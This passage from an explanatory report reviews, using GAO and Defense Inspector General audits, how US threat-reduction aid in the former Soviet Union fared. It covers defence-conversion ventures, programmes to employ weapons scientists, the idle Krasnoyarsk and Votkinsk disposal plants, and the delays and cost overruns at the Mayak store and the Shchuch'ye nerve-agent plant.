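Misunderstandings about cash caused trouble in Belarus and Ukraine. Belarusian officials expected money from the American government and did not realise that help would come through private companies, as equipment and business advice. Some Ukrainian companies thought the department would pay them directly. The American partners in Belarus cited this confusion, along with the political and economic climate, as a reason all three ventures there failed. These partners had an interest in blaming something other than their own business plans, and the audit does not include the Belarusian side.

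Governments also blocked projects that their own enterprises had joined. Ukrainian customs would not let in equipment for a factory making power-station controls, even though, according to Defense officials, an agreement between the two governments should have allowed it. In Kazakhstan, a telecommunications venture had permission to carry data but was still waiting for permission to carry voice calls, which it needed to make a profit.

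Weak demand appears to have been the main cause, and missing capital and official obstruction made conversion harder. The confusion over cash may have mattered a great deal in Belarus, but it cannot explain why Russian clinics did not buy the hearing aids. Better selection might have avoided some of these problems, since a careful investor would have asked who would buy the product and whether they could pay.

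### The Defense Enterprise Fund

The Fund was better able to act like a careful investor. It had approved $2.8 million for a venture with a Russian company that made air-conditioning and pressure systems for MiG fighters and wanted to supply civil aircraft. Few people were buying new Russian aircraft, so the American partner did not draw on the money. The Fund also lent money to the excavator venture in St Petersburg, which was working at full capacity by early 1997. Its American partner wanted to expand and its Russian partner did not, so the Americans bought the Russian share. Fund officials called the project a success. The venture had created about 100 jobs, but its building had no connection to weapons of mass destruction, and the Russian defence enterprise no longer had a stake in the business.

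The department did not supervise the Fund closely. By the end of 1996 it had held two of the half-yearly reviews that the grant agreement required. Both were informal, and board members could not recall hearing about the results. The Fund tracked its financial returns but had no benchmarks for measuring whether it was converting defence industries. Its plan for supporting itself from 1998 was due by September 1995, but the department was still waiting for it in early 1997. The Fund objected that Congress had not intended it to face the same oversight as an ordinary grant recipient. GAO largely agreed and asked only that both sides do what the grant agreement required.

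By December 1996, the Fund had spent $6.8 million on running costs and invested only $16.6 million, or about 41 cents in running costs for every dollar invested. The auditors found that its yearly costs, relative to the size of its grants, were similar to those of ten other American enterprise funds in the region. The ratio of running costs to investments is a harsh measure for a young fund that had reason to be cautious, but it does show how expensive it was to find suitable businesses.

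Congress limited Defense Department funding for conversion and shifted the work towards other departments. By 1994 it had capped spending on the Fund. That October, GAO suggested that Congress withhold large sums for new Russian conversion projects until the first ones had shown results. The Defense Department disagreed because it thought it was too early to judge them. The department had originally proposed $118 million for the Fund, but by 1997 its officials expected the total to stop at $71 million. The Fund had already been granted $51.7 million, and the State Department's aid budget was due to provide the next $15 million, with perhaps another $5 million later. These sums add up to roughly the expected total, which implies that the Defense Department's own contributions had ended.

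### Paying the scientists

Meanwhile, the Energy Department had started with weapons scientists instead of factories. Under Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, which began in 1994, American national laboratories paid former Soviet weapons institutes to do civilian research. American companies were then meant to take over the funding and turn the results into commercial products that would eventually create permanent jobs.

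Government Executive's *Avoiding Armageddon* (1999) reported that the scheme had redirected the work of more than 6,100 scientists and that about 75 companies had contributed $38 million over four years. It supported more than 400 projects at about 170 institutes, some of which credited it with keeping them open, according to the Arms Control Association's *Maintaining the Proliferation Fight In the Former Soviet Union*. But much of the employment was part-time, and research grants did not necessarily lead to lasting civilian jobs.

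Most of the money also stayed in the United States. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999) found that 63 percent of the $63.5 million it examined was spent there and 37 percent went to the institutes. The auditors could not tell how much of the institutes' share reached the scientists. Congress later limited the national laboratories to 35 percent of the scheme's funds. It also asked for a list of the most successful projects, with the number of jobs each had created (*50 USC 2562*).

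In 1998 the Energy Department added the Nuclear Cities Initiative. About 760,000 people lived in Russia's ten nuclear weapons cities, which outsiders needed permission to enter. Russian officials wanted 30,000 to 50,000 new jobs there over the next several years as the weapons complex shrank. The initiative started in three of the cities, Sarov, Snezhinsk and Zheleznogorsk. By December 2000 it had spent $15.9 million and was employing about 370 people, most of them part-time, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2001). Russian officials said that most of the scientists it paid were still working on weapons on a government salary.

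Only $4.7 million of the $15.9 million had been spent in Russia. The national laboratories spent $10.7 million in the United States, three-quarters of it on overheads and staff. American officials described these as start-up costs that would fall once businesses arrived. A Russian deputy minister said he had expected about 65 percent of the money to reach his country and wanted to know what had happened to it. He added that the low spending in Russia emboldened Russian officials who suspected the scheme was a way to collect weapons data. Congress then told the department to spend no more than 49 percent of the 2001 budget in the United States.

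About half of the 26 projects were not designed to create jobs for weapons scientists. They paid for things such as school exchanges and medical equipment, which the Energy Department hoped would make the cities more attractive to investors. None of the business people GAO interviewed said this would make them more likely to invest. The department also gave the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development $1.5 million to set up small-business lending in the cities, but most of the borrowers were shopkeepers and traders.

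Eight projects aimed to build lasting businesses, but only one had created jobs. In that project, six former employees of the weapons institute in Snezhinsk had left to start a company selling and servicing bar-code equipment, with $395,000 from the scheme. A much larger project in Sarov planned to make kidney dialysis products in former weapons-assembly buildings. The Western company involved expected to employ about 150 people, but production had not started.

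As with the cola plant, the initiative started projects before local partners had agreed to them. The Energy Department spent about $114,000 studying whether farmers near Zheleznogorsk could grow canola for oil. The mayor preferred barley, which could feed livestock and be made into beer and vodka that could be taxed, and the American official promoting canola could not get into the city. The initiative's director told GAO that officials had approved projects without a full review because they wanted to start quickly and engage the Russians. Unlike the older Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, the new scheme did not at first require projects to have a business partner. GAO's auditors thought that most of its early commercial projects would have failed the older scheme's tests.

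Better screening could not solve the problem of access. The Energy Department listed 25 times since 1999 that Russia had refused its staff or other Americans entry to one of the three cities. Visitors had to apply at least 45 days ahead, which several companies said would seriously harm their business. The rules could also depend on which American programme the visit was for. One fibre-optics project was cancelled after a laboratory official could not visit the institute in Snezhinsk to see the equipment, although he had seen the same equipment two years earlier on a trip for Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention.

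The most successful business that the auditors saw in the closed cities was a large American computer company's operation in Sarov, which had received no American government money. It had been running for about seven years and employed about 100 former weapons scientists. This shows that a company could tolerate the access rules if it wanted the scientists' skills enough, though one case cannot show that aid was unnecessary.

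In 2001 GAO recommended that the Energy Department consider merging its two schemes. The House of Representatives approved a plan to merge them that year, but the Senate wanted to keep the Nuclear Cities Initiative separate and limit it to three cities, according to the Congressional Research Service (2001). The department later combined the two schemes under the name Russian Transition Initiatives.

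The older scheme lasted so long that by 2007 many of the people it paid were too young to have worked on Soviet weapons, as Digges (2008) reported from another GAO audit, and some of the money was helping Russia and Ukraine train new scientists. The auditors also found that the Energy Department had no plan for ending the scheme, according to Government Executive's *GAO lashes U.S. effort to employ Russian weapons scientists* (2008).

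## Why were two missile-disposal plants paid for and never used?

In the 1990s the Defense Department ordered two plants in Russia to destroy missile parts. One ended up with nothing to process, and the other never got the land it needed. The department spent $195.2 million on the two, according to *Management Structure of the Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* (2004), a report by its Inspector General. The Inspector General, the department's internal auditor, investigated both projects at the request of the Deputy Secretary of Defense.

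### The fuel plant at Krasnoyarsk

Many Soviet missiles ran on heptyl, a liquid fuel, and an oxidiser called amyl. Workers had to drain both before they could cut up a missile, and by the mid-1990s Russia's storage tanks for heptyl were full. Russia asked for help disposing of 30,000 tonnes of heptyl and 123,000 tonnes of oxidiser.

The department first offered incinerators and tanker railcars under an August 1993 implementing agreement. In spring 1994 it changed the plan. A contractor would build a plant to turn the heptyl into a commercial product, and the department would supply tank containers, flatbed railcars and cranes to move the fuel. In April 1995 the American firm Thiokol won the contract to build the plant at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The department later agreed to pay for equipment and infrastructure that Russia had promised to finance.

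The two processing units should have started work by the end of 1997. They were still not running in early 2002, and the contractor hoped to start them that July. A Russian official later said that neither country had understood how complicated the new technology was.

Meanwhile, Russia had found another use for the fuel. Its Proton rocket, which carries satellites into orbit, burns about 175 tonnes of heptyl per launch. In September 1993, a month after the implementing agreement, the United States signed an agreement that let Russia sell launches to international customers, for up to 20 main payloads by the end of 2000. Russia stopped making new heptyl in the mid-1990s, converted a factory to reprocess the old fuel, and decided in 1996 to use it for commercial launches. The Russian Ministry of Defence, which owned the stored heptyl, sold it to the Khrunichev space centre.

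American officials first heard about this in informal conversations in January 2002. On 13 February the head of the CTR directorate at the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which had run the programme since 1998, telephoned the Russian Aviation and Space Agency. An official there confirmed that the heptyl had gone to the Proton programme and to missile tests, and said the storage tanks were almost empty.

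The DoD Inspector General's *Cooperative Threat Reduction Program Liquid Propellant Disposition Project* (2002) records that the department had paid out $95.5 million for the plants by July 2002. About $10.1 million of this was for an amyl plant that never got beyond design, although GAO later gave roughly the full sum as the cost of the heptyl plant alone. The department had spent another $41.7 million on moving and storing the fuel. Russia did use the equipment bought for this, which in effect helped supply its launch business.

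The department cancelled the amyl contract in July 2002, but was still paying more than $197,000 a month to guard and maintain the idle heptyl plant. In February 2003 the Deputy Secretary of Defense approved its dismantling. The agency planned to send the steam boilers to other CTR projects and hand over the hydrogen generators for reuse or sale.

### Russia's explanation

In a May 2002 letter, the head of the Russian agency's missile department pointed out how late the plant was and said that Russia had turned to the stored heptyl in 1996, when Proton launches began to increase. The following month he told American visitors that the delay had made little difference. The second account is more convincing, because Russia decided to use the heptyl before the plant was due to open.

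The evidence for the supposed increase in launches is weaker. Russia launched 13 Protons in 1994 and nine or fewer in each of the next five years. The end of heptyl production is a better explanation, because even a steady launch programme would then have had to use old stocks.

It is also unclear how much fuel the launches used. The DoD Inspector General counted 102 launches of heptyl-fuelled rockets between 1995 and June 2002, which burned about 12,500 tonnes. The auditors reached a possible total of more than 25,000 tonnes by assuming, as Russian officials had said, that Russia also test-fired every rocket with a full load of fuel. An American space official told them that such tests do not always last as long as a flight. American officials had never measured the contents of the tanks, so they could not check how much heptyl Russia had at the start or how much was left.

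The Russian project manager said he learned of the launches only in December 2001, because his office did not coordinate with the parts of his agency that dealt with space launches. He assigned 75 percent of the blame for Russia's silence to the Ministry of Defence and 25 percent to his agency. The ministry had kept asking him when the plant would be finished, which led him to think it was still needed. The auditors did not ask the ministry for its side.

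The ministry may have wanted both the fuel sales and the disposal plant. Russian officials said the ministry still saw a need for the plant because nobody knew how many launches there would be. A plant built with American money was cheap insurance against a fall in fuel sales, and the ministry had little reason to tell the Americans that the plant might stand idle.

The wasted money did little harm to disarmament. The department had wanted to keep full tanks from delaying the destruction of missiles, and the launches emptied the tanks.

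### The rocket-motor plant at Votkinsk

Solid-fuel missiles posed a different problem, because workers can't drain solid propellant as they can heptyl. The department planned a plant that would burn the propellant out of the motors in a closed system and then destroy the empty cases. In April 1997 it awarded Lockheed Martin a $52.4 million contract to build the plant at Perm, in the Urals, and dispose of 916 motors by the end of 2002.

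Officials had already received two warnings about local opposition. In January 1997 the panel that evaluated the bids said that an environmental permit could take much longer than the company expected, and called this "a political rather than a technical issue". In mid-April a senior official at the Russian Ministry of Defence wrote that the authorities in Perm would block the plant and that Moscow probably could not change their minds. He mentioned a chemical weapons plant that local people had stopped. DoD received his letter before it awarded the contract, according to its Inspector General's *Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* (2003).

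He was right about Perm, where the local government rejected the plant in December 1997 after a vote by residents. Later that month the Russian prime minister moved the project to Votkinsk, a town in the Udmurt Republic where most of the motors had been made. The department accepted the new site in February 1998.

Opposition in Votkinsk was just as strong. Interfax's *Udmurtia Opposing Missile Engine Utilisation Plant* reported a local environmentalist's complaint that the site was only three kilometres from the reservoir that supplied the town's drinking water, and that the wind would carry the exhaust over the town. In a January 1999 referendum, 94.6 percent of Votkinsk voters opposed the plant, on a turnout of just over 50 percent, according to Interfax's *Russia's Udmurtia gives up construction of rocket engine disposal facility*. The prospect of 300 to 800 jobs was evidently not enough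 to win people over.

The Americans kept spending. The table is based on the DoD Inspector General's figures for each stage.

| Period | Spent | Position in Russia |
|---|---|---|
| April 1997 to May 1999 | $17.5 million | Feasibility study under way |
| May 1999 to July 2001 | $55.0 million | Government agencies reviewing the study |
| August 2001 to April 2003 | $27.2 million | Study approved, but no land |

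The Udmurt authorities put off a decision on the land until after local elections in April 2002. In July Russian officials promised that the department would have the land by the end of September. In October the Russian Aviation and Space Agency suggested ending the project because the republic's terms were unacceptable. One of its managers then proposed a third site, but the American programme manager refused because another move would add cost and delay.

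In December the American project manager went to Russia to press for a decision. District officials told him it would be "political suicide" for the town's leaders to ask Moscow for the land while the republic's leaders were against the plant. Udmurt officials said more than 80 percent of the population opposed it. In January 2003, Russia formally recommended ending the project.

By then the department had spent $99.7 million. Contractors had designed the plant and built a warehouse, an office building, a gravel road, wells, a power line and a gas pipeline, but had not started building the plant itself. Interfax reported that the plant had been given a plot of land. The report probably refers to the supporting works, which the republic had allowed in 2001.

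In its formal letter, Russia also questioned the plant's capacity and complained that the plant could not start burning motors before 2007. These concerns may have made Russian officials more willing to give up, but the votes in both towns leave little doubt that local opposition was real.

This failure did more harm to disarmament than the one at Krasnoyarsk, because Russia still had the motors. Russia proposed burning them on open-air stands, including one at Perm, where residents had rejected the enclosed plant. The department estimated that new storage and burn stands could cost it another $44.9 million.

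### What the auditors blamed

The DoD Inspector General found that Russia had never promised to deliver any heptyl. Under the 1993 agreement, Russia only had to tell the Americans what equipment and services it needed. The two sides changed the plan in 1994 through letters and a joint statement, which contained no promise either. None of the documents set out what would happen if Russia withheld the fuel.

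American access rights were also weak. The department had to give 30 days' written notice of each inspection and could carry out no more than three a year. It had no right to enter the Ministry of Defence's tank farms, and its policy officials said they had never asked for that right.

The department did have the right to inspect the fuel-transport containers it had supplied, but it used this right badly. Teams went to Russia in 1996, 1998 and 1999. On two of these trips, they found that Russia was using some containers for mélange, an oxidiser from shorter-range missiles. In 1998 and 1999 they mostly checked serial numbers against a list and noted each container's condition. They had neither the equipment nor the training to look inside safely, so they relied on their Russian escorts to tell them what the containers held. Railway records might have shown shipments to launch sites, but the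 teams had no right to see those records.

The inspections stopped after June 1999. The two governments had just extended the umbrella agreement, and the extended agreement required new inspection procedures. The Pentagon's policy office did not arrange to discuss these with Russia until July 2002, so the gap was largely the Pentagon's fault.

US officials had also known for years that the fuel, heptyl, had another possible use. In December 1992 Russian officials told them of a plan to use about 3,000 tonnes for space launches. Defense officials, however, told GAO that the Russians had said the commercial space programme could not use it. Russian officials may have said different things at different times. Either way, US officials should have questioned the 3,000-tonne figure, because Russia's launches had used more than 1,800 tonnes in 1992 alone.

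The 1993 commercial launch agreement gave officials another reason to ask whether Russia would use the fuel elsewhere. Yet the agency left out that risk when it began listing the project's risks in 2000, though it included the training of Russian operators and the effects of leaving equipment outdoors. The agency told the auditors that it assessed risks only after the department had identified a requirement and begun planning how to meet it. By then, officials were unlikely to ask whether Russia needed the plant.

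The Russian body responsible for the project changed twice. The Committee for Defence Industries signed the 1993 agreement, the Ministry of Economics replaced it in 1998, and the Aviation and Space Agency took over when Russia abolished that ministry in 2000. The DoD Inspector General did not name these changes as a cause of the failure. They are unlikely to have helped, but the bigger problem was that the Ministry of Defence, which owned the fuel, was never the executive agent.

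The findings on the motor plant were similar. The implementing agreement did not mention the plant or make Russia responsible for finding land. The department had signed a single contract for all the design and construction, with no set points at which to stop and reconsider. It did not require a contractor to monitor progress on the land until March 2002, and it first listed the land as a risk a month later.

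The DoD Inspector General found no evidence that American officials had ever asked Russia to provide the land. But the previous project manager had kept records on a laptop, and someone had since erased them, so officials may have made the request and lost the record.

The projects lacked senior oversight, which the DoD Inspector General concluded may have contributed to the losses. The Pentagon posts responsible for overseeing CTR projects were empty from October 1998 to July 2003, after an attempt to abolish the office to cut staff. Another office took over formal responsibility, but an official there told the auditors that he had spent less than 40 hours on the programme in over two years.

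The vacancies may help explain why the department kept spending money on the projects, including the $55 million it paid for the motor plant while Russian agencies reviewed the feasibility study. They can't explain how the projects began, because the department signed both main contracts before October 1998.

### Would a binding duty have helped?

The DoD Inspector General recommended that future agreements commit Russia to delivering the material, give the department access to it and include remedies if Russia failed to use the assistance. The department accepted all three in principle but said remedies might not be useful "from a policy perspective" and promised only to look into them.

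It did not explain this doubt, but the most natural penalty, cutting off aid, could have left the United States facing missiles that it wanted Russia to destroy. The department could also have required Russia to repay the money, but Russia might have refused to sign such an agreement or to pay later.

A delivery duty could still have been useful before the department signed the Thiokol contract, because the Russian executive agent would have needed the Ministry of Defence's consent to accept it. If the ministry had refused, the department would have learned of the problem before it spent much money. The Russian project manager said that the Americans should have had an agreement with the ministry.

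The ministry might well have agreed, though, because its tanks were filling up and it had not yet decided to use the heptyl for launches. It could have signed in good faith and changed its mind in 1996. American officials would then have needed access to the tanks to discover the change. Regular measurements would probably have shown the stocks falling, and the department might then not have ordered the amyl plant in 1999. Access therefore looks more useful than a remedy in this case.

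A donor also has less bargaining power once it has paid for most of a building. In 2003 the department demanded that Russia commit to how much material it would put in the new nuclear store, and threatened to suspend aid. The minister for atomic energy replied that the title of the existing agreement already reflected Russia's responsibilities, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Cooperative Threat Reduction Construction Projects* (2003).

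How much a binding duty would have helped with the motor plant depended on whether Moscow could overrule the Udmurt Republic. Russian officials gave conflicting answers. In December 2002 they said the federal government could allocate the land itself, although this might take a long time. The following month the agency's head wrote that Russian regulations required local consent. The mayor of Votkinsk also expected protests if Moscow forced the plant on the town.

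It would have been better to secure the land first. The DoD Inspector General calculated that the department could have saved $82.2 million by stopping after the feasibility study in May 1999 and waiting for a site. Waiting would have delayed the plant if Russia had eventually provided one. But by May 1999 the department already knew what had happened in Perm, and Votkinsk had held its referendum four months earlier.

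Paying for results would have avoided much of the problem. In its submarine project, the department paid Russian companies as they dismantled the submarines, and in 2003 it proposed to pay Russia a fixed fee for each rocket motor after it was burned. If the recipient doesn't do the work, it doesn't get paid, so the donor has less need of a remedy. However, the recipient must have somewhere to do the work, so the department was also considering help with the burn stands.

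### The reforms after 2003

Some changes began before 2003. In July 2002, the department held the first of its twice-yearly executive reviews to examine projects that depended on unwritten Russian promises. It also began dividing new work into three phases so that it could stop a project before paying for all of it.

In July 2003 the department filled the empty oversight posts. That September it secured an amendment to the implementing agreement in which Russia committed to using American help with its solid-fuel missiles. Under the negotiated terms, Russia would destroy its SS-24s by the end of 2008 and its SS-25s by the end of 2016. It would also obtain the land and permits for the burn stands.

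The department then introduced joint requirements and implementation plans, which set out what each government had to do on a project. In one missile project, for example, the United States had to build storage facilities and Russia had to supply a schedule for delivering the missiles. If either side failed to meet its obligations, the other could stop work. American officials used this power in 2004 to halt new construction at the chemical weapons plant for about three months, until Russia dropped a demand for design changes.

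Each project also got a senior official who had to approve its move from one phase to the next. Project managers had to write down in advance the conditions for continuing and for stopping, and to set a target and a minimum for each measure of progress. For instance, the target for eliminating the SS-24s was March 2008, and the latest acceptable date was August 2008. If a project was in danger of missing a minimum, the manager had to warn the senior official.

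The best evidence that this worked comes from Ukraine. In 2003 the department dropped a plan to eliminate SS-24 missiles there while the project was still in development, because it considered Ukraine's preferred method of destroying them too risky. In a similar review of the motor plant in 1999, the department would have had to deal with the missing land before spending most of the money.

In its 2005 audit, GAO concluded that the department's management had improved. American teams made 165 trips to meet officials in recipient states in 2004, compared with 70 in fiscal year 2001. Of the 30 officials GAO interviewed, 24 said the new system had helped projects. But these officials were running the programme, and the system was less than two years old. It was too early to tell whether it would prevent another expensive failure.

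GAO also found that better management could not remove the risk of depending on another government. Russia took more than 18 months to sign an agreement on transporting and securing nuclear weapons, because it did not want to reveal the location of storage sites it planned to close. Kazakhstan took more than six months to sign a routine annual amendment on biological security. When Russia reorganised its government in 2004, the department had to renegotiate its implementing agreements with new agencies. The department also finished the nuclear material store without an agreement letting Americans check what Russia put inside.

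The department could have fixed one remaining weakness without foreign help. In 2001 GAO had recommended that it evaluate how well its aid was working, and the department had agreed to do so periodically. By June 2005 the department had completed 77 projects but had no process for reviewing them and passing on the lessons. GAO recommended such reviews, and the department again agreed.

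## Why did the largest facilities run late and over cost?

Russia did use the two most expensive facilities the Defense Department helped build there, unlike the plants at Krasnoyarsk and Votkinsk. One, at Mayak in the Urals, stores nuclear material from dismantled warheads. The other, at Shchuch'ye in the Kurgan region, destroyed shells filled with nerve agent. Both opened years late and cost the United States more than it had planned.

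The table compares the largest facilities with a simpler purchase, the containers that hold the material at Mayak. Most of the figures come from GAO and the DoD Inspector General. All costs are the American share and are not adjusted for inflation.

| Project | Early estimate | Latest figure | Planned date | Actual date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containers | $50 million for up to 10,000 (1992) | $69.2 million for 33,293 | September 1997 | July 1998 |
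| Mayak store | $275 million for 50,000 containers (1996) | $346.9 million for 25,344 containers (2003) | 1999 | Built December 2003, first used July 2006 |
| Shchuch'ye plant | $900 million (1995) | $1,039 million | December 2004 | 2009 |

The containers arrived ten months late, but they cost about $2,100 each, less than half what the department had first budgeted. Once a container design has passed its tests, a factory can make thousands of copies without needing building permits.

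For Shchuch'ye, the size of the overrun depends on which estimate is used. The $900 million estimate rested on very little design work, and by 1999 the department expected to pay $750 million. The final cost is 15 percent above the first estimate and 39 percent above the second. The length of the delay also depends on which schedule is used. The planned date comes from an October 1997 schedule that brought the opening forward by about two years because Russian officials had publicly promised an early start. American officials doubted this schedule when they signed it, and eight months later they replaced it with one that had the plant opening in June 2006. The plant opened about three years after that more realistic date.

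### A smaller store at a higher price

In the early 1990s Russian officials said they lacked secure storage for the plutonium and uranium from dismantled warheads, and that the shortage might slow dismantlement. American agencies could not confirm this, but the Defense Department agreed to help design a storage facility in October 1992 and to help build one in September 1993. The first plan had two sites, Tomsk and Mayak. Russia and the United States dropped Tomsk in January 1994, but they still wanted the Mayak facility to have two wings, with room for 50,000 containers.

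In November 1994 Russia's atomic ministry decided on its own to store the containers vertically instead of horizontally. The change wasted about a third of a $15 million American design project. By 1996 the design was nearly two years behind schedule.

That year the department told Congress that it would pay no more than half the cost of the store, or about $275 million. Russia was supposed to pay the other half, but by 1999 it had budgeted only about $45 million, and its officials had said in April 1998 that they could not contribute much more. The department put off the second wing, gave itself until 2002 to finish the first, and raised its own limit to $413 million. Congress later restricted the store to one wing.

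According to figures GAO reported in 1999, the department expected in 1996 that the full store would cost about $550 million, with Russia paying half. By 1999 it expected to pay $642 million itself if it built both wings, on top of $45 million from Russia. The total had risen by about a quarter, but the American bill had more than doubled, mostly because Russia was no longer covering half the cost.

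At Mayak, the United States wanted the store at least as much as Russia did, so its threat to stop paying was weak and Russian officials had little to lose by asking for more. In 1998 the department refused about $76 million of extras, including a garage, a car wash, a bus station and an oversized heating plant. It agreed to pay for a fire station after the Russians argued that they needed several of the extras to get the store certified. Russia really was short of money, though, and its economy collapsed in the middle of that year.

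The last American estimate, $346.9 million, was below the $413 million limit. Bellona, a Norwegian environmental group, reported that the store cost $412 million and that the United States paid half. That share conflicts with the American audits, which show that the department had spent $303.6 million by July 2003.

### Proving where the plutonium came from

The department wanted to know that everything in the store came from dismantled weapons, that Russia was guarding it properly, and that none of it would go back into weapons. In January 1996 Russia's minister for atomic energy promised "joint accountability and transparency measures". Talks between the two governments on wider inspections of each other's nuclear material had stopped in late 1995. Russian officials had earlier raised reciprocity at Mayak. The Americans replied that their rights there came from paying for the store, so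 Russia would not get access to American stores in return.

Talks limited to Mayak began in October 1997, and by early 1999 the two sides had drafted many of the terms. Under the draft, American monitors could inspect the store six times a year and download data from the sensors tracking each container. Once a year they could pick up to 120 storage shafts at random, check the tags on the containers and scan one container from each shaft. Russia would also promise not to remove material, except in an emergency, without first assuring the United States that it would not be used for weapons.

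Russia and the United States could not agree on how to prove that the plutonium came from warheads. Russia intended to reshape the plutonium parts before sending them to the store at Mayak. Measurements there could show that the metal was weapons grade, but they would be much weaker evidence that it came from a dismantled warhead. The Americans asked to measure the parts before reshaping. Russia refused, partly because the United States had paid for nothing at the reshaping plant and partly because the measurements would reveal sensitive information.

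This conflict was hard to resolve with better drafting, because the shape of a part was useful evidence to the Americans for much the same reason that Russia wanted to hide it. The National Security Council eventually told the department to settle for confirming that the material was weapons grade.

Congress had tried to force an agreement by blocking the store's fiscal year 1998 money, but the law required only an agreement "incorporating the principle of transparency". In August 1999 the Secretary of Defense told Congress that the department had reached such an agreement, although the detailed protocol was unfinished. The two sides had held 17 rounds of talks by July 2003 but still had no protocol that November. The DoD Inspector General concluded that the department would have been in a stronger position if it had settled the terms before spending the money. That seems right, though the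 store might then never have been built.

A Russian state commission accepted the Mayak storage building on 10 December 2003, and Russia planned to start loading it after tests that would last until mid-2004. The first material did not arrive until 11 July 2006, according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2006), a website on Russia's nuclear arsenal. NTI's *Mayak Production Association* says that the Russian and US governments had resolved their disputes over transparency, access and liability. The website left open the possibility that the United States had instead given up. That doubt deserves some weight, because a 2006 report by the Managing the Atom project, which the website cited, still listed the issue as unresolved.

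The store stood empty for about two years after it should have opened. The delay mattered because Russian officials had told GAO in 1998 that their temporary storage was unsuitable for the long term and relied heavily on guards.

### A store three-quarters empty

The completed wing was meant to hold about 34 tonnes of plutonium and 268 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, with uranium in two-thirds of the containers. But in February 1993, seven months before the Defense Department agreed to help build the store, the United States had agreed to buy 500 tonnes of uranium from Russian weapons, which Russia would first dilute for use as reactor fuel. As at Krasnoyarsk, the material had a buyer, but this time it was the American government. The Energy Department oversaw the purchase while the Defense Department built the store.

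Defense officials told the DoD Inspector General that they did not know how the store's capacity was chosen. By November 2000, their project plan recorded that Russia would not store uranium there. They then paid for a study, which found that the building could safely hold 100 tonnes of plutonium instead. Nearly 40 percent of the material intended for the store belonged to the Russian Ministry of Defence, with which DoD had no agreement.

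In 2003 Russia said it would store 25 tonnes of plutonium and no uranium. That would fill 6,250 containers, taking up a quarter of the store's space and an eighth of the space in the original two-wing plan. Kovchegin (2020), in *Russia's Policies and Approach to Plutonium Management, Use and Disposition*, also puts the amount in the store at 25 tonnes. Another 6,240 containers, made for the second wing, ended up in storage in Barstow, California.

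Most of the money spent on the empty space was wasted, but the plutonium was still worth protecting. By GAO's calculation, 25 tonnes is enough for about 3,100 nuclear weapons. The Defense Department always said that the project's main purpose was safe storage and that proving the material's origin was secondary. By that standard, the facility achieved much of its purpose, but at a high cost per tonne.

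### The nerve-agent plant

The depot near Shchuch'ye held nearly two million artillery shells and missile warheads containing about 5,400 tonnes of nerve agent, or 14 percent of Russia's chemical weapons. The Moscow Times' *Facility to Destroy Chemical Weapons Opens* reports that Senator Lugar recalled at the opening ceremony how a Russian major had shown him that one of the shells fitted inside a briefcase. The department planned a pilot plant that would destroy 500 tonnes of agent a year, and hoped that Russia, with help from other countries, would then copy the method at its other nerve-agent depots.

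Russia had chosen to drain the munitions, neutralise the agent with chemicals and mix the result with bitumen, a kind of asphalt, for storage in bunkers. Russian and American laboratory tests had shown by 1996 that the method worked. Later tests on VX, one of the three nerve agents at the depot, found that the waste could catch fire at a dangerously low temperature. American fire codes would have classed the waste as explosive. Russian engineers changed one of the chemicals, but making enough for testing took several more months. Defense officials admitted that they should have spotted the problem in 1996.

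The basic design was due in April 1998, but the engineers finished it in February 1999. GAO gave two other reasons for the ten-month delay. Russia was slow to provide detailed specifications of its munitions, despite repeated requests, so American engineers could not check that their equipment would open the munitions safely. Russian officials also obtained permits a year late, after new laws gave regional commissions a bigger role.

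### Money held back in Washington

The plant lost $60 million of its $73 million budget for 1996 because the President could not certify that Russia was meeting its commitments on biological weapons. The department moved the money to Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. It later cut about $85 million from the plant's planned budgets for 2000 and 2001 to help pay for Mayak, so Russia's failure to fund Mayak slowed the plant as well.

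Congress then barred the department from spending money from fiscal year 2000 onwards on planning, designing or building the plant until Russia met several conditions. By the time GAO listed them in 2006, they included full information about Russia's stockpile, at least $25 million a year of Russian money, a practical destruction plan and a law allowing Russia to destroy all its nerve agents at a single site. The President waived the conditions on 10 January 2003. Construction started in March 2003, two years later than planned.

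The bar probably did not cause the full two-year delay. The department submitted its first design packages for Russian approval only in March 2001, the month when construction was supposed to start, and by June 2003 Russian authorities had approved 13 of the 38 packages. The department probably could not have built much in 2001 even with the money, although the bar may also have slowed the design work.

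Congress's conditions may have had some effect on Russia. Its spending on chemical weapons destruction rose from about $16 million in 2000 to almost $400 million in 2005, but it also had treaty deadlines to meet. In July 2001 Russia passed the required measure on destroying its nerve agents at a single site. Local officials were furious to learn that this would let Moscow send nerve agents to Shchuch'ye from other depots, and one said that the government had "deceived us". The DoD Inspector General warned that the regional government could suspend the plant's right to the land, so Congress's condition had added to the risk of another Votkinsk. Russia's 2005 plan then spread the nerve agents over five plants, which made the condition pointless.

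### One bidder

Most of the trouble after 2003 came from ordinary construction problems, some of which the relationship between the two governments made worse. Parsons, the American contractor, had to hire from a list of companies that the Russian government drew up and a joint commission approved. Only three of them could handle the larger jobs. Magnitostroy, which had strong support from the Russian government, went bankrupt in 2005 after a senior executive embezzled millions of dollars. Another of the three withdrew that December.

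This left Spetzstroy as the only bidder for the largest remaining job, completing one of the two buildings in which machines would drain and neutralise the munitions. Spetzstroy asked for $310 million. The department had budgeted $71 million, and an independent analysis supported Parsons' estimate of $56 million. When Spetzstroy would not lower its price enough, Parsons cancelled the tender in March 2006, according to GAO. The delay had been costing the department more than $3 million a month since October. The department also accused Parsons of "a lack of urgency".

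Russian bureaucracy added smaller delays. Most American staff received six-month visas and had to keep leaving the country to renew them, which had cost about $3 million in travel by November 2005. A government reorganisation in 2004 abolished the office that granted tax exemptions on imported equipment. For more than six months, no other office could grant them, which delayed construction by three months.

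The project also lacked reliable accounts. In September 2004 the department gave Parsons about $6.7 million to set up earned value management by March 2005. This system compares the work done with the schedule and the budget to give early warning of trouble. GAO checked five months of the system's reports, up to January 2006, and found that addition errors had left out almost $29 million of costs. The department called Parsons' handling of the system a "management failure" and withheld about $162,000 of the company's fee. In March 2006 officials could not say when they would finish the plant or what it would cost.

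### How Russia finished it

Fixing the poor accounts helped to end the deadlock, although they had not caused the failed bidding. Government inspectors approved the system in September 2006, and Parsons then used it to estimate the cost of the rest of the plant. The review showed the project could go $300 million over budget if it continued in the same way. Russian officials said they could finish the plant faster and for less.

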